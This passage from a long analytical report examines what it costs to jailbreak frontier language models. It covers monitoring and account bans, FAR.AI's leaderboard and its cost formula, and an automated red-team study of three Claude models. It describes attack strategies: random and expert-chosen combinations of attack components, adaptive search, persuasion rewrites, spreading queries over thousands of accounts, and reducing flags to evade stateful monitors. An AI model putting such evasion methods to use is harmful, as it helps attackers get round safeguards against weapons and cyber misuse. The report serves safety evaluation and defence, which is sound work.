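cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

The base cost, which includes fees and computing, is small. A flag can cost far more, because flags lead to slower service, suspension or a ban. The institute's $330 figure assigns no cost to flags. In the attacks on image classifiers that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, the classifier flagged 50% to 84% of queries.

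If a classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the developer closed each account after 20 flags, the search would produce 330,000 flags and use up 16,500 accounts, each lasting 40 queries on average. Neither assumption comes from the institute's test, and the number of accounts depends heavily on both.

| Share of queries flagged | Flags before closure | Accounts used | Average queries per account |
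|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 16,500 | 40 |
| 50% | 100 | 3,300 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 3,300 | 200 |
| 50% | 1 | 330,000 | 2 |

At $1 each, the 16,500 accounts cost the attacker 50 times as much as the queries. At $20 each, they cost $330,000, a thousand times as much. Identity checks work by raising this price. An email address is almost free, while a verified phone number, a payment card or a government document is harder to obtain in bulk.

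Rate limits slow an attack, but they are a serious obstacle only when accounts are hard to get. At 1,000 queries a day per account, sending 660,000 queries would take 660 days with one account but less than a week with 100.

Developers gain even more by recognizing which accounts belong to the same attacker. If a developer links the attacker's accounts in groups of 100 and closes a whole group after 20 flags in total, the same search uses up 1.65 million accounts instead of 16,500.

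All these measures have to work during the search, because a finished jailbreak gets past the classifier and sets off few flags. Someone who buys or copies a jailbreak doesn't have to search.

### Earlier research on image classifiers

Years before anyone built classifiers for chat models, researchers had measured attacks on image classifiers by the number of accounts the attacker needed. In these attacks, the attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and sends thousands of nearly identical pictures to find an alteration that works. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each user's recent queries and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar ones. If they were too close, the system reported an attack and could close the account.

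Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If each detection meant losing one account, a single altered picture would require hundreds or thousands of accounts. The researchers then adapted the attacks to avoid detection. The version they considered most effective still set off 97 detections per success and succeeded in only 76% of cases.

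Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time and money an attacker would need to avoid detection while keeping one account. If the system stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for old ones to expire, and producing one altered picture takes more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to push them out with unrelated pictures, which raises the fees from about $20 to $1,500. The 100-hour storage would cost the defender at most 14 cents per user per month.

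*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the 2019 system caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight's detector rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. It cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that such detectors remain insecure.

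Attackers can also redesign a search to trigger fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by sending hundreds of times more unflagged ones. In the hypothetical case above, a 7.3-fold reduction would still leave about 45,000 flags and use up about 2,260 accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. These results all come from images, so it is uncertain whether text attacks allow similar reductions.

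Some of the same signals exist in text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for many near-duplicates of previously refused requests, which it calls a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts.

### What developers do about repeated flags

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes some of the company's enforcement steps. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. When a customer organization's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. The warning period protects customers who have made a mistake or have one bad user, but an automated search can send many queries in that time. OpenAI can act faster against individual users by delaying answers while it runs more checks or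 by blocking them.

Blocking an individual requires knowing who sent the request. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these companies assign each user a stable code. It also warns that blocks work only if the company stops blocked users from opening new accounts. A developer's defense against repeated attacks can therefore depend on how carefully its customers check their own users.

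Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also looks at behavior over time. It scores each customer's usage for signs of abuse, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many accounts were used to search for jailbreaks. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for government identity documents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

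### Attackers with thousands of accounts

An amateur would struggle to obtain 16,500 accounts, but some organizations already control that many. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and copy its abilities. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

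These accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, compared with 40 queries in the hypothetical search. This may be partly because requests meant to copy a model's general abilities look harmless individually, while a search for a weapons jailbreak repeatedly triggers the classifier. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronized timing, and has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts.

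Detection becomes much harder when nothing connects the accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful task into individually permissible requests and send them from separate identities. They conclude that a monitor needs further help, such as a reliable way to link identities or a barrier to creating new ones. This case is harder than the institute's attack because none of the requests has to look suspicious, whereas an automated search against a classifier produces flags, even if the developer can't tell who is behind them.

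A developer can also look for changes in traffic as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a method that compares batches of queries with past harmless traffic. It detected attempts to copy a model in batches that mixed queries from many users. A similar method might reveal a jailbreak search spread over thousands of accounts, although the paper did not test this. The developer would still have to work out which accounts to close.

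### False accusations and privacy

Closing accounts after a fixed number of flags would punish legitimate heavy users. If a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless queries, as Anthropic's latest version may, a customer would get 20 flags after an average of 40,000 harmless queries, which a busy company could send in a day. A developer could instead act on the share of queries flagged, but an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless requests.

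Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. They measured how often it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. With Llama-3-70B as the monitor, the figure rose from 71% when it judged prompts singly to 86% when it judged each user's prompts together. But when attackers mixed in many harmless prompts, the monitor wrongly flagged more innocent users. The attackers in this study split up harmful tasks instead of searching for a jailbreak, so the monitor had fewer obvious signs to detect.

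People who work in security and biology are especially likely to be mistaken for attackers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company's monitoring may flag legitimate research, and describes human review and warnings before an individual user loses access. Users can appeal, but OpenAI cannot currently lift a block on an individual user's identifying code. For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described a plan to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. That would disrupt professionals less, but OpenAI would lose the account history that exposes a long search for a jailbreak.

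Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The reversals were 0.4% of all bans in that period. This isn't the rate of mistaken bans, because some wrongly banned people never appeal.

Monitoring over time also requires developers to keep or analyze more of what people write. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data, and it applies additional blocks to those customers' individual requests. Microsoft lets some customers apply for modified abuse monitoring. Developers can reduce the intrusion by storing less. OpenAI asks companies to scramble usernames before sending them, and Chen and colleagues stored compact numerical summaries instead of pictures. Identity checks also create a privacy risk because the developer or its contractor has to handle users' documents.

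### Models on the attacker's own hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without sending requests to the developer, so no account system can monitor its use. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. An attacker who can get the help they need from an open-weight model has no reason to risk thousands of accounts on a closed one.

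Attackers can also use a local model to prepare an attack on a closed service, where the developer can't see the work. They still have to test the attack on the real classifier, and if it fails, each revision they try risks another flag.

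## FAR.AI's estimate of the dollar cost of a jailbreak, July 2026

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks AI models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It estimates tens to hundreds of dollars for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. The ranking is well supported for the kind of attack FAR.AI tried. The dollar amounts are much less certain, partly because FAR.AI published two measures of cost, and both apply only to someone who already has its tools.

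### 1,500 attacks fixed in advance

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 components. Most of these came from published research, public code and online forums. FAR.AI adapted them because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Software drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

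All 1,500 attacks were static, and each could carry any harmful request. FAR.AI sent them through the developers' paid APIs, so the results measure the combined effect of refusal training, classifiers and any other safeguards the developers had in place.

FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical information that has little use except to cause harm, and half state a harmful purpose openly. When FAR.AI made each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

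FAR.AI tested the attacks in three rounds because running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 tries per model. In the first round, it tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. In the second, it used 24 other requests per domain and again kept attacks that succeeded on at least half. In the last, it ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The first round took only 60,000 tries per model and should have lost few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail it less than 3% of the time.

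An automated judge counted an answer as successful if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful points FAR.AI expected. Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of unsuccessful answers and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, although some jailbreaks make a model less capable. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave, cites one study in which jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92% and a newer one in which recent models lost almost none. Gleave concludes that developers should not rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

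### Random and expert-guided search

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts are large enough to show a difference between the models, unlike the handful of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's bug bounty. The 95% interval for the share of random attacks that are universal is about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. FAR.AI also tested two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak for either.

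The raw counts understate the value of expertise because the expert wrote half as many attacks. For Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for the random ones. For Gemini, 46% were universal, about 26 times the random attacks' 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model or domain, so tailored attacks might have done even better.

The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more efficiently. The two searches' success rates across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model had a rank correlation of 0.93, meaning that the combinations ranked in nearly the same order for both. The expert mostly used a small set of components that worked well, while the random search wasted many tries on components that made no difference or reduced the chance of success. The expert's jailbreaks were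 also more likely to work in several domains. Gleave attributes this to people being better than automated search at recognizing patterns that work generally.

Because of this correlation, a developer can use a cheap random test to find which domains need work, even though the test greatly underestimates how many jailbreaks a skilled person would find there.

### The cost formula

The simplest way to price a jailbreak is to divide total spending by the number found. But an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who goes through the random attacks one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the rest more thoroughly. The expected cost is:

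cost = price per attempt × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × candidates tried before success × correction for near-duplicates

The *price per attempt* is the average fee for one try, based on how much text the target model reads and writes.

The part in square brackets is the expected number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and the share *s* that pass this first screen get another 95 each, for a total of 103. If 5% pass, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75.

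The longer test is there because eight attempts can't establish that a jailbreak is universal. A candidate that really works on 60% of requests will succeed on at least six out of eight, or 75%, almost a third of the time. Timm and colleagues wanted a test that would wrongly accept a candidate with a true success rate of 75% no more than 5% of the time, but would accept one with a rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of attempts is:

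n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% limits. The 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Rounding up gives 103, but this number comes from the model, and the last round of the actual test used only 72 requests per domain.

The cost model's pass mark is looser than this calculation assumes. A candidate passes if it succeeds on at least 78 of the 103 attempts, and a candidate with a true success rate of 75% would do so nearly half the time. Keeping that error to 5% would require about 85 successes. Timm and colleagues partly compensate by marking down borderline candidates beforehand. A candidate that measured exactly 75% in testing counts as about a third of a success, while one that measured 80% counts almost fully.

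The number of *candidates tried before success* is the size of the pool divided by the number of successes expected in it. If 20 candidates in 1,000 would pass, the attacker has to try about 50.

The *correction for near-duplicates* equals 1 if the successful candidates share no components and grows as they share more. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. That is a reasonable view of the model's security, because one fix might stop all ten versions. But the attacker in this cost model picks candidates at random and is just as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones, so the correction raises the estimate even though the attacker spends no more.

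In an invented example, each attempt costs $0.02, 5% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 is universal, and the correction is 1.5:

$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $19

An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate 103 attempts would pay about $155. FAR.AI estimates that skipping the screen makes a jailbreak roughly five to eleven times as expensive, depending on the model and domain.

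### Two prices for one jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figures are averages. It spent $58 per universal jailbreak found by random search for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The modelled costs to a single attacker are mostly higher:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
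| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The two measures can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. In the modelled costs, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search found a jailbreak. The correction for near-duplicates could explain the reversal if Grok's cyber jailbreaks were numerous but similar.

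The announcement also reports that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300". This is true of the averages, but none of Gemini's modelled costs is below $300. The announcement describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain tested. However, the $58 average counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

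The headline of a Russian news story (Antipov, 2026), *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"), overstates FAR.AI's result. The $58 figure is an average over all five domains. FAR.AI's modelled cost for radiological and nuclear requests is $136, and its judge did not check whether any instructions would work.

FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold also mixes the measures, because it compares the $58 average with a modelled bound of over $14,000. With modelled costs for both, the bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain. The gap is still very large, but its size depends on how FAR.AI calculated the bound.

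### What "over $14,200" means

A search that finds nothing has no successes to divide by, so Timm and colleagues use the *rule of three*, a standard estimate of the highest success rate compatible with seeing no successes. If *n* independent random draws all fail, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,000 draws, that limit is 0.3%. At this rate, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 0.997^1000, or about 5%, and an attacker would need about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. The cost formula converts this number into dollars.

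Timm and colleagues interpret the result as 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, "an attacker will have to spend at least $14.2k to find it". The calculation doesn't support that, because $14,200 is the average cost at a success rate of 0.3%, and a random search can succeed well before reaching the average. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak before spending $14,200 and about a 10% chance before spending $1,420.

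The bound also applies only to someone drawing at random from this pool. A universal jailbreak outside the pool could be cheap or expensive to find, and 1,000 failures inside it don't show which. The search method also matters. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks from the same components were 12 and 26 times as likely to be universal as random draws. The expert's 500 attacks on Fable and Sol also failed, which is useful evidence, but the rule of three doesn't cover them because they were not random draws.

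The announcement gives a more carefully worded estimate that an attacker would "likely" need more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak "in this way", meaning with FAR.AI's method.

Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 bound for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, which is puzzling because the price per attempt should differ between models. They also give the same bound whether or not the attacker screens candidates. If almost no candidates pass the screen, screening reduces the attempts per candidate from 103 to about eight and should lower the bound almost thirteenfold.

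Grok's results suggest that its bound in biology should be much lower than $14,200. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search, or $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks. The first round alone took 40,000 attempts, so the average attempt cost no more than about nine cents. At that price, giving 103 attempts to each of 333 candidates would cost about $3,100, and eight attempts each would cost about $240. The $14,200 therefore looks like a single cap applied to every empty entry. It can't be used to rank Fable against Sol, or to show that Grok is as hard to break in biology as Fable.

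### How the settings change the price

Timm and colleagues also checked how much the modelled costs depend on their own choices, using each model's median across the five domains. The first screen affects the cost most. Without one, the cost is $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. A screen of three attempts reduces these to $122 and $285. With 30 attempts, they rise again to $323 and $979, because the attacker spends too much on candidates that will fail.

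The cost also rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts in the longer test, which Timm and colleagues varied from 21 to 441. Many attackers would need far fewer than 103 attempts, because someone with ten questions has no reason to pay for statistical confidence about a whole domain.

Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% of requests lowers the modelled cost, even though more reliable jailbreaks are rarer. This happens because the formula always tests for a gap of ten percentage points. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 142 attempts, but telling 90% from 100% takes only 25. The modelled cost covers testing a jailbreak as well as finding one, and the saving on testing outweighs the extra spending on the search.

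Grok was the cheapest model to break in every variation, followed by Gemini, and Fable and Sol were always at the cap. That makes the ranking more convincing than any particular dollar figure. But all the variations used the same pool of attacks, so they don't test whether other kinds of attack would work, which is the main uncertainty for Fable and Sol.

### Costs outside the formula

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because, according to Timm and colleagues, searching separately against each model would have been too expensive for so many attacks and requests. They also note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore probably matters most for Fable and Sol. The UK AI Security Institute used an adaptive attack to beat an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers.

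Gleave does not regard Fable and Sol as unbreakable. According to the interview notes, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. The formula doesn't include wages for those weeks, which might come to more or less than $14,200.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of building the toolkit. Someone had to collect and adapt the components, write software to combine them, and set up a judge. If this work cost $30,000, an invented figure, it would add about $370 to the cost of each of the 81 jailbreaks that the random search found for Grok and Gemini. An attacker who wanted only one jailbreak would pay the whole $30,000. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates assume access to FAR.AI's tools, and that for anyone else they show relative difficulty, not an absolute price.

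A low-skilled attacker without the toolkit might therefore pay much more than $58, while an expert who has it might pay less. The random search simulates an unusual attacker who has a professional's tools but does not know which ones work.

The formula also omits the cost of flags and bans. Gleave considers bans a weak defense at present because resellers make it cheap to replace a closed account. He proposes that developers require a minimum deposit for each account, so that every ban would cost the attacker money without users having to prove their identity.

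### Biology and the change from Grok 4.3 to 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

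The biological result is probably a real improvement, but ten jailbreaks from one expert may share a few components, so a single change could have stopped them all. The judge also missed a third of the successful biology answers in the comparison with human labels, so even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request might score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. This makes the zero less reassuring, but it doesn't explain the drop, because FAR.AI used the same judge for both versions of Grok.

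Input blocking may be part of the explanation. FAR.AI recorded how often each system rejected the plain requests before the model began to answer. Grok 4.5 rejected more than 80% of those in biology, about 39% in chemistry, and less than 10% in the other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected at least 97% in biology and less than 3% elsewhere. For both models, random search found universal jailbreaks in every domain except biology. Claude Fable 5 rejected every plain request in all five domains.

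Blocking requests at this stage is not sufficient, and other defenses can also work. In the modelled costs, Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in chemistry, even though the system rejected more plain requests there than in any other domain except biology. GPT-5.6 Sol let through at least 97% of the chemical requests at this stage, but no attack on it was universal. Its refusal training or later checks must have stopped them.

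Gleave attributes the strength of safeguards in biology partly to timing. Developers began with biological weapons because their voluntary commitments focused on them, and safeguards take about a year to become ready for use. He also thinks the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology. In chemistry, international treaties already list weapons agents by name, and the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. If he is right, developers can extend their defenses to chemistry but may have to block more harmless requests to do so.

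### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist known or easily discovered attacks of the kind tested, in all five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on defenses that several developers already use, so a model that fails it has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with published methods. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

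Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and classifiers that run on its activations. They also advise developers to test combinations of attacks, since a defense that stops each attack alone may still fail when several are combined.

Gleave would prioritize monitoring the conversation while making the model reason before it answers, because a jailbroken model tends to reveal in its reasoning what it is about to do. He is more cautious about activation classifiers, which take little compute to run, because several defenses that read the same activations may fail together. That risk is smaller when a developer pairs an activation classifier with one that reads the text separately, as Anthropic did.

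The first version of the leaderboard covers only models that developers keep on their own servers. According to the interview notes, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. It is still working out a fair standard for open-weight models.

Newer models have since replaced some of those in the test, and their published results often use other units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. A November 2026 report put that chance at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar costs, even with the price of each attempt, because an average doesn't show whether any single attack is universal.

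## An automated test of three successive Claude models, 2026

Nicola Franco, who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin, used software to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Under the strongest kind of attack, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the requests, Fable 5 to 5.0% and Fable 5.1 to 8.8%. Franco counted single harmful answers instead of universal jailbreaks, and covered many kinds of harm besides weapons and cyberattacks. The rates are therefore a better guide to ordinary misuse than FAR.AI's dollar costs, but they depend heavily on the automated judges that decided which answers were harmful.

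### Four classes of attack

The requests fall into ten categories, including cybersecurity, privacy, economic crime, child safety, copyright and harmful advice. A language model with its refusals removed ran on Franco's own hardware and wrote the attack prompts without help from a human expert. It had access only to the text that the target returned.

In *adaptive search*, the attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the ones that come closest to working and develops them further. In *iterative refinement*, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal. In *one-shot persuasion*, it rewrites the request once to make it seem acceptable and does not receive the reply. *Fixed templates* change every request in the same way. One-shot persuasion and fixed templates are static attacks.

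The first version of the study, AI4I's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It came out on June 15, according to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026), so it tested Fable 5 with its launch safeguards and not with the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic retrained while the model was unavailable. Franco later added Fable 5.1 and had a stricter panel of judges reassess the earlier answers. The revised success rates are:

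| Attack class | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so the two models' rates are not directly comparable. Franco ran adaptive search and one-shot persuasion on every request for all three models, which allows a matched comparison. These two attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest model.

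The table exaggerates the gap between adaptive search and fixed templates because an attempt means something different in each. An attempt at adaptive search can include several prompts and answers on one request, while an attempt with a fixed template is a single prompt. Franco tried six templates on every request. The 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 are 0.17% of 46,956 attempts, but they could cover as many as 80 different requests, or 1.0% of all requests. Per request, adaptive search was at least eight times as successful as the six templates together, whereas the rates in the table differ by a factor of 50.

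Unequal budgets can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The first led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both could collect up to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack ran, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Each test used only 50 requests.

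Franco concludes that disguising a request with a fixed template no longer works on frontier models. The results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 support this, but both models come from one developer. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among its static attacks, which usually combined several components.

### The newest model and a newer attacker

Adaptive search succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests to Fable 5 and on 685 of the same requests to Fable 5.1, a difference far larger than chance would normally produce. It succeeded 667 times against Opus 4.8, nearly as often as against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest model, came last on the matched set because of one-shot persuasion, which succeeded 597 times against it, 235 times against Opus 4.8 and 33 times against Fable 5.

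But Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Both attackers were modified versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. The earlier one had 32 billion parameters and the later one had 27 billion. If the newer attacker writes better prompts, Fable 5.1 would have a higher rate than Fable 5 even if it were no easier to break.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the difference between attackers explains the whole gap. First, the two attackers are similar in size and design. Second, a better attacker should not make a target look safer, but the success rate of adaptive search in child safety fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Third, a better attacker should help every class of attack about equally, but the success rate rose 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for adaptive search.

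The last reason is weak because a better attacker could make much more difference to one-shot persuasion than to adaptive search. In one-shot persuasion, success depends on how well the attacker writes its only prompt, while adaptive search gives a poor writer several chances to improve. The fall in child safety is stronger evidence that the targets changed, but it can't show how much of the rise elsewhere came from the attacker.

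Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. Franco treats the direction of the change as reliable, but not its size. That seems reasonable for persuasion, where the gap is very large. For adaptive search, the gap is less than twofold, and the difference in attackers could plausibly account for all of it.

### Prompts that got no answer

The models also differed in how often they returned any text. In the matched set, Opus 4.8 did so in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. An empty response can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that returned text.

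| Attack class and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, answered only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, all | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Excluding the unanswered attempts removes most of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search but makes little difference under persuasion, where Fable 5.1's rate is still about 14 times Fable 5's. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted adaptive search largely by not answering, and that the real difference between the models is how well they resist persuasion.

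Whether Fable 5's empty answers should count in its favor depends on what caused them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but not Opus 4.8, among the models with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Opus 4.8 may still have had some classifier protection, since Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can cut off answers from Claude 4 and later models. If classifiers caused most of the empty answers, excluding those attempts leaves out the effect of the safeguard that stopped them. An attacker gains nothing from a blocked request, so the rate for all attempts is the better measure of the whole system. The rate for answered attempts more closely reflects the model's own training.

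The second rate is an imperfect measure even of training, because each model answered a different set of prompts. The 56% of attempts that Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder to resist, on average, than the 91% that Opus 4.8 answered. A fairer comparison would use only requests that all three models answered, although the wording would still differ because an adaptive attacker changes its prompts for each target.

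### What further refinement bought

Adaptive searches that succeeded usually did so early. The first round produced 364 of the 670 successes against Fable 5.1, and 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 that the original panel had confirmed. The yield had fallen sharply by the third and final round. Iterative refinement could run longer, but most of its successes against Opus 4.8 also came in the first two rounds.

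The odds of breaking a request to Fable 5.1 fell after the first round, probably because the easiest requests broke first. The first round broke about 4.7% of the requests, and the next two together broke about 4.1% of the remainder, or roughly 2% per round. Later rounds would have had fewer successes even at constant odds, because fewer unbroken requests remained. But three rounds at the first round's odds would have broken about 13% of all requests, and the actual figure was under 9%.

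Franco infers from the early successes that a working jailbreak costs little. That holds for requests where the attack works, but an attacker doesn't know in advance which those are. Adaptive search succeeded on only about one request in 20 against Fable 5, so someone who needed an answer to one particular question would usually have failed after all three rounds. A three-round search also can't show what a much longer one would find. Testing thousands of requests is not cheap either, and Franco abandoned iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 after running out of credit.

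The searches that beat Anthropic's dedicated classifiers were far longer than Franco's. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack took about 660,000 queries, and bounty participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's finished system, which took 30 hours. Those attackers wanted one method that would work on many questions about weapons, whereas Franco counted a harmful answer to any one of thousands of requests as a success. The UK attack's only feedback was also whether the classifier blocked a query, while Franco's attacking model could read the target's replies and respond to its objections.

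### Categories without a dedicated classifier

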